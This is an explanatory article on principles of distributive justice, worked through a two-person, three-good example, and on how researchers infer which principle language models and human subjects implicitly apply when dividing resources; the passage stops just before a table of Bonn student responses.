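# Which distributive principles language models apply when they allocate resources

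## Principles for dividing things and where they disagree

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that deals with how a society, an institution or a single decision-maker should divide goods, money, work, medical care and other benefits and burdens. Philosophers and economists have proposed many principles for doing this, and different principles often lead to different divisions of the same things. People have recently begun to consult large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text after training on a great deal of it) about such decisions. Any division a model proposes will fit some principles better than others, even if nobody has told the model which to follow. Computer science researchers therefore give models division problems and compare the answers with the divisions that follow from each principle and with those that human subjects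 choose.

Most of the experiments involve dividing a fixed stock of things among a fixed group of recipients. An *allocation* specifies who receives what, including anything that nobody receives. A recipient's *utility* is the value they place on their share, and the experimenter usually supplies this value as a number. A *planner* is a decision-maker who divides things among others and receives nothing.

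### Two people and three goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four language models on division problems and designed one small problem so that several principles would each lead to a different allocation. Two people, here called Ruth and Karl, want three goods. Ruth values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Karl values them at 35, 40 and 25. The goods can't be split, a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, and the planner may discard goods. Since each good can go to Ruth, to Karl or to nobody, there are 27 possible allocations. The discussion below mainly concerns four of them.

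| Ruth gets | Karl gets | Thrown away | Utilities (Ruth, Karl) | Total | Lowest | Gap | Product | Who envies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | nothing | (80, 40) | 120 | 40 | 40 | 3,200 | Karl |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | nothing | (45, 65) | 110 | 45 | 20 | 2,925 | Ruth |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | (45, 40) | 85 | 40 | 5 | 1,800 | nobody |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | (35, 35) | 70 | 35 | 0 | 1,225 | Ruth |

The least demanding principle is *Pareto efficiency*. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In symbols, where uᵢ is the utility of recipient i, no other allocation has uᵢ′ ≥ uᵢ for everyone and uᵢ′ > uᵢ for at least one person. The allocations in the first two rows are efficient, but the last two are not, because handing over the discarded good would help one person and hurt no one. Giving Ruth all three goods and Karl none, for (100,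 0), is also efficient, so choosing among efficient allocations requires another criterion.

### The largest total

A *utilitarian* planner chooses the allocation with the largest sum of utilities:

maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where n is the number of recipients. When values simply add up, the planner can go good by good and give each one to whoever values it most. Good 1 goes to Ruth (45 against 35), good 2 to Karl (40 against 20) and good 3 to Ruth (35 against 25). Ruth ends up with 45 + 35 = 80 and Karl with 40, and no other allocation reaches 120.

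Utilitarianism goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, but the argument that matters most for these experiments comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) describes someone who must choose between two social systems and has the same chance, 1/n, of landing in each position in either. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which equals the system's average utility when every position is equally likely. For a fixed number of people, the system with the highest average also has the highest total. For example, someone with an even chance of being Ruth or Karl expects 60 from (80, 40) and 55 from (45, 65), and so chooses the first.

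John Rawls made the classic objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarians fail to take seriously that persons are separate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), a utilitarian prefers a society where one person has 1 and another has 100 to one where both have 20, because 101 is more than 40. In the case of Ruth and Karl, moving from (45, 65) to (80, 40) means that Ruth gains 35 and Karl loses 25. The sum rises by 10, but none of Ruth's gain goes to Karl.

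Adding up utilities is also difficult because it requires comparing welfare between people. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, asked how anyone can know other people's welfare well enough to apply a principle of justice. If Karl's numbers are doubled to 70, 80 and 50, as if he had reported on a different scale, he values every good more than Ruth does, and the utilitarian planner gives him everything. Harsanyi answered that people compare each other's needs and satisfactions every day, within families and as voters, and cannot avoid doing so. The experiments mostly avoid the problem by stipulating the numbers. This simplifies the arithmetic, but a model that handles stipulated numbers well has not shown that it can judge how much something is worth to somebody.

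### The worst-off recipient

A *maximin* planner makes the lowest utility as high as possible:

maximise min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The lowest utility is 40 in (80, 40) and 45 in (45, 65), so the maximin planner moves good 3 from Ruth to Karl. This lowers total utility by 10 and raises the minimum by 5. When two allocations tie on the worst-off person, a common refinement called *leximin* compares the second worst-off, then the third, until they differ. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* gives the example of gains of (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest gain in both is 2. Leximin favours the first because its second-lowest gain is 6 rather than 5, and the 55 does not affect the ranking.

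Experimenters usually credit the rule to Rawls; Hosseini and Khanna, for example, call it "Rawlsian maximin". Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own class, talents or aims. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which he called the difference principle. Some researchers have since tried the veil of ignorance on models directly.

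The experiments divide three goods between two people, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains, the difference principle is for choosing a society's economic system after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are secure. Legislators apply it when they design institutions, but judges and administrators do not apply it to single cases. It measures people's positions by income, wealth, powers and offices, whereas the experiments use utility. The "least advantaged" are a class, such as unskilled workers, and not whichever individual does worst in a particular division. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) also insists that his criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The experiments' "maximin" is therefore a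 borrowed decision rule, and a model's choice of (45, 65) does not show that it follows Rawls's principle.

Harsanyi's main objection is that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain and however much others lose. He described a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle, as Harsanyi read it, gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", never meant for a doctor and his patients. Harsanyi thought this a very poor defence, since a health system faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. Whoever was right, the experiments apply maximin at the small scale where Rawls declined to defend it, so his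 reply does not weaken the antibiotic objection there.

Harsanyi's second objection was that a maximin chooser behaves as if sure, or nearly sure, of ending up in the worst position. In the example, the allocation (45, 65) gives 5 more than (80, 40) to whoever comes last and 15 less to whoever comes first. A chooser who maximises expected utility would prefer (45, 65) only if the probability of coming last were above three quarters.

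### Equality and levelling down

Maximin is often mistaken for a principle of equality, but a maximin planner does not mind a gap so long as the person at the bottom does as well as possible. Equality proper is about the gap itself:

Δ = (highest utility) − (lowest utility)

An allocation is *equitable* if Δ is as small as possible, and *perfectly equal* if Δ is zero. In the example, a planner reaches zero by giving good 3 to Ruth and good 1 to Karl, for (35, 35), and throwing away good 2, which Karl wants most. Giving good 2 to Karl would result in (35, 75), and giving it to Ruth would result in (55, 35). Neither change would hurt anyone, but both would make the allocation unequal.

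Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means removing an inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Compared with (45, 65), perfect equality at (35, 35) leaves Ruth 10 units worse off and Karl 30. Equality would not require this loss if the planner also had 20 units of money, worth one unit of utility each. She could keep (45, 65), pay Ruth the 20, and reach (65, 65) without wasting anything. Here there is no money and the goods are indivisible, so she can reach equality only by lowering both utilities. Only one other allocation out of the 27 closes the gap completely. It gives nobody anything, and judged by Δ alone, the resulting (0, 0) is as good as (35, 35).

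Hardly anyone holds so bare a view, and *inequality aversion*, the willingness to give up some utility to narrow gaps, is more plausible as a description of what people want. A simple way to write it subtracts a penalty from the total:

maximise (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) − λΔ

where λ says how much total utility the planner would give up to shrink the gap by one unit. With λ below 0.5 the planner still chooses (80, 40). Between 0.5 and about 1.67 she chooses (45, 65), and from there up to 3 she chooses (45, 40), already discarding a good to keep Karl from getting ahead. Above 3 she settles on (35, 35). At λ = 4, for instance, the four scores are −40, 30, 65 and 70, in the order of the table. Inequality aversion is thus a matter of degree, and only strong versions of it lead to waste.

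Derek Parfit gave the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism its standard form. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he wrote that if it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, then a world in which some people see well and others see poorly would be better in one way if everybody went blind. Parfit thought this objection forceful but not decisive, since it is not absurd to hold that such a change is better in one respect. Temkin goes further in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), arguing that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. But those Parfit calls moderate egalitarians hold only that a levelled-down outcome is better in one respect, and still think it worse all things considered. They would therefore refuse (35, 35) when (45, 65) is available. A person or model that picks (35, 35)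 has either acted on a stronger principle than moderate egalitarianism or not noticed the alternative.

Parfit's own proposal was the *priority view*, on which there is more reason to benefit people the worse off they are. The strength of that reason depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compared this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them. Someone who holds this view can favour the poor and still see nothing good in taking resources from the rich if the poor will not receive them.

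### Envy and proportional shares

Apart from Pareto efficiency, every principle so far requires the planner to set Ruth's utility beside Karl's. *Envy-freeness* avoids that. An allocation is envy-free if no recipient would rather have another's bundle, judged by his or her own values:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of recipients i and j

where Aᵢ is the bundle that recipient i gets and vᵢ is the value recipient i places on a bundle. Doubling all of Karl's numbers makes no difference to whether he envies Ruth.

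Under the utilitarian allocation, Karl gets 40 but values Ruth's two goods at 35 + 25 = 60, so he envies her. Under maximin, Ruth gets 45 but values Karl's bundle at 20 + 35 = 55, so she envies him. Ruth also envies Karl under perfect equality, because she values her own good 3 at 35 and his good 1 at 45. In the allocation (45, 40), each person has their favorite good and neither envies the other.

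The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a division of resources is equal only if no one prefers another person's bundle to their own. He imagined shipwrecked people on an island, each with the same number of clamshells, bidding for its resources until the division meets this condition. Their bundles differ because they want different things.

*Proportionality* is an older standard. The formal study of fair division began with the cake-cutting problem that Steinhaus introduced in 1948, according to *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations*, and a proportional division is one in which each of n people gets at least one nth of what he or she thinks everything is worth:

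vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(all the goods) / n

Ruth and Karl each value the whole lot at 100, so each would need 50, and none of the 27 allocations gives both of them that much. When all three goods are handed out, a person who likes their own bundle at least as much as the other's must value it at 50 or more. Therefore no allocation that uses all three goods is envy-free, and (45, 40) avoids envy only because good 3 is discarded.

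The main weakness of both standards is that they can be impossible to meet when goods are indivisible. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest example, in which two people want the same indivisible good and envy is inevitable. The paper uses a looser test, *envy-freeness up to one good*, which allows i to envy j only if removing one good from j's bundle would end the envy. Both (80, 40) and (45, 65) pass. Oddly, giving nobody anything also satisfies strict envy-freeness.

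### Nash welfare, between the total and the minimum

*Nash welfare* is the product of the utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean:

maximise u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The rule of maximising the product of people's values is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used the product in his work on bargaining. Low values reduce a product more than they reduce a sum, so Caragiannis and colleagues place the rule between Bentham's sum and Rawls's minimum. They also prove that, with additive values, a division that maximises the product is always Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good.

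Nash welfare, the product of everyone's values, can distinguish between divisions that have the same total and the same minimum. A user of Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions, tried its demonstration with three people and five goods, with each person valuing every good at 200. The site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Giving two people two goods each and the third person one would have been more equal, but both divisions have a total of 1,000 and a minimum of 200. The product is 24 million (600 × 200 × 200) for the site's division and 32 million (400 × 400 × 200) for the more equal one. Spliddit has since switched to Nash welfare.

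For Ruth and Karl the product sides with the utilitarians, 3,200 against 2,925. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, describe a single formula that contains all three rules:

(u₁^ρ + u₂^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 the formula is the utilitarian sum. As ρ approaches 0 it ranks allocations as Nash welfare does, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches maximin. With the numbers above, the preferred allocation changes from (80, 40) to (45, 65) when ρ drops to about −1.1, well below the Nash value of 0. Economists call ρ the inequality aversion parameter, but it covers only the mild kind of aversion. For any finite ρ the formula's value rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, so no value of ρ selects (35, 35) over (45, 65), which gives both people more.

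Nash welfare gives no guidance when somebody has to go without, as when three people share two indivisible goods, because the product of their utilities is zero under every allocation. Like envy-freeness, it is also unaffected by the scale of each person's numbers. Doubling Karl's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking of allocations stays the same. This is helpful if Karl just tends to use larger numbers, but much less helpful if he needs the goods twice as badly.

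### Need, merit and desert

None of these formulas includes who the recipients are or what they have done. Suppose Ruth made goods 1 and 3, or Karl was destitute before the division. If the six numbers stay the same, every principle above gives the same answer as before.

Utilities can partly reflect need, since medicine is worth more to someone who is ill. But in these problems they usually measure only what a person gets from the division, not how well off that person was beforehand. The "worst-off recipient" is then whoever gets the least, who could also be the richest. Harsanyi's cancer patient is worst-off in the more ordinary sense of being in the worst condition before anything is divided.

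Merit is ability or achievement, and desert is what someone is owed for what he or she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* treats desert-based principles as separate from welfare-based principles and the difference principle. Dworkin's followers ask how people's choices should affect what they receive. For example, they ask whether a person who grew apples on her land owes anything to a neighbour who used his to build a swimming pool, and whether someone with a taste for oysters should get extra money to be as content as everyone else. Hosseini and Khanna cite studies in which people divided things differently once they knew something about the recipients' needs and merits.

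### What it means to apply a principle implicitly

A model *implicitly* applies a principle when its choices form a pattern that the principle would predict. Harsanyi used the word in much this way. Someone who chooses to receive $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if that candidate loses, implicitly puts the chance of a win at one half or more, whether or not they thought of a number. Similarly, a model that consistently gives each good to whoever values it most is implicitly utilitarian. It need not hold a belief about justice, and it might name a different principle if asked.

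Hosseini and Khanna's tests of four 2024 models, all since replaced (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro), show why the distinction is needed. In their written explanations, the models often misused the definitions of fairness or described an aim that did not match the division they gave. The explanations also showed them handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. For Ruth and Karl, that procedure gives (80, 40) without any comparison of totals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give each person one favourite item and discard the rest if necessary. Here that gives (45, 40), the envy-free answer, although the procedure doesn't include a check for envy.

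A single choice is therefore weak evidence of the principle behind it. Someone who picks (80, 40) may be maximising the sum, maximising the product, or working down the list of goods by habit. These methods give different answers only on problems with other numbers.

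## How a principle is inferred from a model's choices

Researchers infer which principle a model implicitly applies by giving it many problems about dividing resources and checking which principle would have led to the same answers. Economists developed these methods to study people, and researchers apply them to language models with few changes.

### Problems on which the principles disagree

The simplest method is to write problems in which each principle selects a different allocation, and then count how often the model picks each one. Many natural-looking problems fail at this. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, give an example in which person 2 chooses how to divide money among three people, herself included:

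| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Person 2 (the chooser) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 21 | 24 | 30 |

If the only options are A and B, someone who dislikes inequality picks B, but so does someone who wants the largest total or who cares most about the poorest person. Suppose a third option, C, gives everyone more than B but is less equal. People who want the most for themselves, the largest total or the most for the poorest person would then pick C, and only someone who values equality for its own sake would have a reason to pick B.

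A menu for Ruth and Karl, the two recipients in the earlier example, works the same way. From (80, 40), (45, 65) and (35, 35), a utilitarian planner picks the first option, a maximin planner picks the second, and a planner who cares only about the gap picks the third. A planner who maximises Nash welfare also picks the first, because it has the largest product. A menu of (90, 30), (75, 42) and (50, 45) separates this planner from the utilitarian, because the first option has the largest total, the second has the largest product and the third has the largest minimum. Researchers therefore need several menus, and they need to vary the order of the options in case the model favours whichever comes first.

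### Fitting a CES welfare function

Counting choices puts a model into a category, but a decision-maker may fall between two principles. To measure where, researchers fit a formula with an adjustable parameter. For planners, they often use the formula with ρ from the previous section, known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) welfare function, which runs from utilitarian at ρ = 1 towards maximin as ρ falls. Each choice a planner makes rules out some values of ρ. The scores of (80, 40) and (45, 65) are equal when ρ is about −1.07, so a planner who picks (80, 40) has a higher ρ than that, and one who picks (45, 65) has a lower one. For (100, 20) against (50, 50), the threshold is about 0.35. A planner who picks (80, 40) from the first pair and (50, 50) from the second must therefore have a ρ between about −1.07 and 0.35, a range that includes Nash welfare at 0. More problems narrow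 the range further.

Real choices rarely all fit one value of ρ, so researchers add a rule that allows for mistakes. In the most common one, the logit rule, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(k·V(a)) / [sum of exp(k·V(b)) over all options b]

where V is an option's score and k is the *precision* of the choices. If k is zero, every option is equally likely. If k is very large, the option with the highest score is almost certain. The researcher multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices the model made, and looks for the values of ρ and k that make this product as large as possible.

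No value of ρ in the CES formula favours an allocation like (35, 35) that leaves everyone with less. If a model picked (35, 35) every time from the menu of three, the logit rule could give that option a probability of at most one third, and only at k = 0. The best-fitting estimate would therefore be k = 0, which represents random choice, even though the model was perfectly consistent.

### Fitting a penalty for inequality

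The alternative for a planner is the earlier formula with λ, the total minus λ times the gap, which gives the three allocations scores of 120 − 40λ, 110 − 20λ and 70. The planner switches from (80, 40) to (45, 65) at λ = 0.5 and from there to (35, 35) at λ = 2. (The second switch comes sooner than in the previous section because (45, 40) is not on this menu.)

| Allocation | CES, ρ = 1 | CES, ρ = −1 | CES, ρ = −2 | Gap, λ = 0.25 | Gap, λ = 1 | Gap, λ = 3 |
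|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 40) | **120** | **26.7** | 35.8 | **110** | 80 | 0 |
| (45, 65) | 110 | 26.6 | **37.0** | 105 | **90** | 50 |
| (35, 35) | 70 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

With two recipients, the score at λ = 1 is always twice the minimum, because subtracting the gap from the total leaves two copies of the smaller number. A λ of 1 is therefore maximin, and a λ between 0 and 1 is a mixture of the total and the minimum. Extra utility for the better-off person counts against an allocation only when λ is above 1. A fitted λ of 0.8 is thus no evidence that a model dislikes inequality as such, since a planner who cared only about the total and the worst-off person would produce the same number.

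Distinguishing inequality aversion from maximin requires options like (35, 35), which have a smaller gap between recipients but a lower minimum than the alternative. With two recipients, such an option must also have a lower maximum, so choosing it means accepting less for both the better-off and the worse-off recipient.

For people who receive a share themselves, economists usually use a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, set out in a review of such models. With two people it is

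U = own payoff − α × (amount by which I am behind) − β × (amount by which I am ahead)

and with more people the penalties are averages over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead. Suppose Ruth herself must choose between (45, 65) and (35, 35). The first is worth 45 − 20α to her and the second 35, so she gives up 10 to bring Karl down if α is above 0.5. The other parameter governs generosity. Handing over one unit when ahead costs one unit and narrows the gap by two, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.5. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates both parameters from a bargaining game, gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. At those values Ruth would choose (35, 35).

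In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) expressed the rival theories in terms of the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff when ahead of them and when behind. Both inequality aversion and a combined concern for the total and the worst-off imply a positive weight when the person is ahead. When behind, an inequality-averse person puts a negative weight on the other's payoff, while someone who cares about the total still gives it a positive weight.

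### Checking that the choices are consistent

An estimate of ρ or α means little if the choices contradict one another. Economists check for this with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Someone who picks A when B is also available reveals a preference for A over B. Picking A over B and B over C also reveals a preference for A over C, through a chain. GARP requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never picks B when A would have cost less than the whole budget.

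For example, suppose someone has 60 tokens to divide with a stranger. In the first problem, a token is worth 1 point to her and 2 to the stranger. She keeps 50 and passes 10, for payoffs of (50, 20). In the second problem, the values are reversed, and she keeps 10 and passes 50, for payoffs of (20, 50). In each problem, she could have had the payoffs she chose in the other for only 45 tokens, so no stable preference, generous or selfish, explains both choices. The usual measure of this inconsistency, the *critical cost efficiency index*, is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget to make the contradictions disappear. Here it is 45/60, or 0.75. A perfectly consistent person has an index of 1, and researchers often accept anything above 0.95.

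Testing whether choices satisfy the axioms of revealed preference is informative only if random choices would usually fail. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, simulated 50,000 people choosing at random and found that 78% of them violated the axioms on a set of eight budgets and 95% on a set of eleven.

Passing the consistency check doesn't show that a person is fair, since someone who always keeps everything is as consistent as someone who always splits equally. Ordinary budgets also require people to allocate every token, so people can't level down, which would mean reducing inequality by discarding some. Still, the check has become a normal first step. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), for instance, Buchanan and Foster established which axioms each model satisfied before estimating its aversion to financial risk.

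### What human subjects chose

Andreoni and Miller had 176 volunteers from economics courses divide tokens with an anonymous partner for real money, at different exchange rates. Only three had a consistency index below 0.95. About 23% always kept everything, 14% always gave both people the same payoff, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever got more out of them, which maximises the total. After assigning everybody else to the nearest of these types, the researchers classed 47% of all participants as selfish, 30% as maximin and 22% as utilitarian, so an average over everyone would describe very few of them. Among those who did not fit a type exactly, the estimated ρ was 0.62 for the selfish group, −0.35 for the maximin group and 0.67 for the utilitarian group.

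On those budgets, an equal split is consistent with both maximin and a preference for equality. To separate the two, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of the subjects fixed numbers of tokens and let them set each token's value between 0 and 10 cents. A subject with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could leave the value at 10 cents, so that the subject got $1 and the partner $13, or cut it to 6 cents, so that they got $0.60 and $7.80. Eight subjects cut the value at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than their partner, and only one cut it to zero.

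Charness and Rabin found a similar minority among 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, 31% chose (400, 400) over (750, 400). The second number is the chooser's own payoff, so they gave up nothing to close the gap. In another game, none of 36 people gave up their own 200 to close the gap by denying the other person 800. In a third, about half gave up 25 units so that the other person could have 750 instead of 400, even though this put that person ahead.

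In the two-person games where only one player made a decision, concern for the total payoff and the worst-off player was compatible with 97% of choices, inequality aversion with 75% and plain self-interest with 68%. These figures favour theories that are compatible with either answer. When each theory is judged only on the cases where it allowed a single answer, the rates are 87%, 46% and 64%.

Engelmann and Strobel used groups of three and, in most of their games, fixed the chooser's own payoff, so she was much like a planner with nothing to gain from the choice. One menu was (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3) and (10, 8, 1), with the chooser always getting 8. The last option is best under Fehr and Schmidt's formula because the richest person's payoff is closest to the chooser's. Of 30 students, 70% picked the first, 27% the second and 3% the third. In another menu, the chooser was the poorest person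 whatever she did, so maximin did not favour any option. On that menu, 60% chose the option with the largest total and 33% chose the one with the smallest gaps.

Engelmann and Strobel then fitted a logit model to the pooled choices. The total and the minimum helped explain the choices, and the Fehr–Schmidt terms added nothing significant. But when they left the minimum out of the model, the inequality term became highly significant. A researcher who omitted maximin would therefore have concluded from the same data that the students were inequality averse.

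Fehr, Schmidt and a co-author replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that this result came partly from the choice of subjects. The students were studying economics or business and had learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found that non-economists cared much less about efficiency. Andreoni and Miller's volunteers also came from economics courses, as did many of Charness and Rabin's in Barcelona. So a model that is "more utilitarian than people" on one benchmark might not be on another with different human subjects.

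People's choices also depend on how the options are described, which a formula containing only payoffs can't account for. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which subjects chose between an equal division and an unequal one with a larger total. Subjects chose the unequal division more often when it was called "more generous" and less often when the equal one was called "more fair".

### An early estimate for GPT-3.5

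Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the budget experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision-maker and divide 100 points between itself and a randomly matched person, at 25 different exchange rates. They repeated this 100 times and gave the same kind of problems to a representative US sample.

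GPT-3.5 was very consistent. It had no GARP violations in 81 of the 100 runs, and its average efficiency index was 0.997, against 0.967 for people. Chen and colleagues then fitted a CES function with an extra weight α on the chooser's own payoff:

U = [α·(own payoff)^ρ + (1 − α)·(other's payoff)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

An α of 1 means pure selfishness and 0.5 means equal concern for both people; this parameter is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α. The estimates were α = 0.512 and ρ = 0.520 for GPT-3.5, and α = 0.735 and ρ = 0.330 for people. If a point is worth twice as much to the other person as to the chooser, the other person ends up with nearly four times the chooser's payoff under the GPT-3.5 estimates, while the chooser ends up with about 1.6 times the other's under the human estimates.

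These figures hold for one format only. When Chen and colleagues kept the same budgets but wrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the average index in this task fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they offered eleven ready-made divisions instead of a free choice, it fell to 0.871. Human consistency also declined under such changes, but by less. The researchers didn't estimate α and ρ for the altered versions because the choices were too inconsistent. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-3.5 had a stable preference with ρ near 0.5 or only chose that way in one familiar format.

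### Other explanations for a pattern

Mistakes can look like preferences. Engelmann and Strobel printed the totals on their decision sheets to prevent arithmetic mistakes, but they still doubted that the 30% who turned down the allocation (16, 8, 5) were all inequality averse. The options became less popular as the total and the minimum fell, as one would expect if people wanted both to be high but sometimes made mistakes. Other experimenters have estimated error rates of nearly 30% by giving people the same choice between two lotteries twice.

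Current models seldom get such small sums wrong, but finding the best allocation can still be difficult. With n people and m indivisible goods, any of which the planner may discard, there are (n + 1)^m allocations, which is 27 for Ruth and Karl but over 60 million for five people and ten goods. A model that fails to find the utilitarian optimum may happen to propose a more equal allocation, and so appear to prefer equality. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering a short menu of allocations with the totals written out. They can also tell the model to maximise the total and check whether it succeeds. If it fails, its answers without that instruction are poor evidence of what it prefers.

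Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness, so their 100 runs were closer to one subject taking 100 versions of a test than to 100 subjects. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but they don't show how it answers other prompts or how other models answer. Comparisons with people are also misleading, because the human average of 0.735 for α covers both selfish people and equal splitters, whereas the estimates for GPT-3.5 were all close together.

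Finally, the test may have been in the model's training data. Public web pages list the payoffs in these classic games and what people chose, so a model could repeat a well-known result without weighing the options. A familiar phrase alone may also prompt a rote answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on a "50-50 split" when the price format was unfamiliar because the phrase is so common in writing about allocation. New numbers and an unusual setting reduce this risk but can't remove it.

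### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to deal with the problem of error directly. Their subjects were three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each playing games with a partner. Apart from a constant, the utility they assumed for a model that earns X while its partner earns Y is

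U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − e·|X − Y| + g·E

where m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money, e is the weight on the gap, and g is the weight on E, a benefit or harm to the environment. A negative e means that the model likes larger gaps. The sizes of m, e and g must add up to 1, because otherwise one could double all the weights, halve the precision and get the same predictions. With a = 0.5 and no environmental term, this is the gap model with λ = 2e/m.

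Abels and colleagues then allowed for five ways a model's choices can depart from this utility. A model may choose imprecisely, as in the logit rule. It may also occasionally pick at random, tend to repeat its last action, look only one round ahead, or give later rounds less weight. All of these can be mistaken for preferences. For instance, a model may put little into a common fund because it gives little weight to its partner's payoff or because it ignores the benefits in later rounds. The researchers estimated all the parameters at once, so the estimates of the preferences reflected uncertainty about these departures.

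The models played three games. In one, contributions raised the players' joint earnings at a cost to the contributor; in another, they averted a shared loss; and in the third, the players drew on a resource that could run out. Each game had 500 scenarios lasting one to five rounds, and the prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed. The models played 100 of the scenarios ten times each, which helped show how much their choices varied under identical conditions. They also took 15 tests made up of one-off choices, including budgets like Andreoni and Miller's. The researchers ran all the games and tests with no instructions about values and again with 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings.

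Without a persona, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in the one-off tests but gave it almost no weight in the games. The difference persisted in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness can't fully explain it. The weight on the gap was close to zero in both settings, whereas in this formula a maximin chooser would have a = 0.5 and a gap weight half as large as the money weight. As far as money was concerned, the one-off choices therefore looked utilitarian and the choices in the games looked selfish.

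The personas help check that near-zero result. Personas told to care only about equality (e = 1) had an average estimate of 0.98 in the games and above 0.99 in the tests, so the method can detect strong inequality aversion. It was less accurate for intermediate values. Personas with a target of −0.5 had an average estimate of −0.27 in the games.

The joint model also predicted choices in scenarios it had not been fitted to, and it did better than two alternatives. One took the preferences directly from the persona's instructions and fitted only the errors. The other fitted the preferences but assumed that the language model made almost no errors. Parameters fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly.

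Better prediction does not prove that the method divides preference from error correctly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish a unique division, and a formula that included other motives might divide the same choices differently. They also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they could not tell whether rewording would change the estimates, as it changed GPT-3.5's choices.

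## Models as planners dividing goods among other people

A planner who keeps nothing has no selfish reason to prefer one allocation to another, so there are fewer possible explanations for its choices. The two main studies of language models in this role used models from 2024. In both, researchers gave the model numbers showing how much each person valued the goods and asked it to compose a fair allocation rather than choose from a list. The models tended towards allocations with a large total value, and sometimes towards envy-free ones. They hardly ever proposed perfect equality, although many people chose it on the same problems.

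### Ten problems for students in Bonn

The human answers come from a questionnaire that 267 students at the University of Bonn filled in during class in 2001, as described in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007). The group included 158 first- and second-year economics students, 58 advanced economics students taking a course on theories of distributive justice, and 51 law students. The questionnaire contained ten hypothetical problems, each with two or three people and three to six indivisible goods. Three problems also included some money. The students had to choose the distribution they personally considered fairest, and they could throw goods away. The instructions stressed that there was no right or wrong answer.

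The student was an impartial arbiter in eight of the ten problems and one of the recipients in the other two. Each person's values for the goods add up to 100, so nobody gets more just by using larger numbers.

The table shows the answers to five of the six problems without money in which the student was an arbiter. For each problem, it gives the allocation with the smallest gap and the main alternative.

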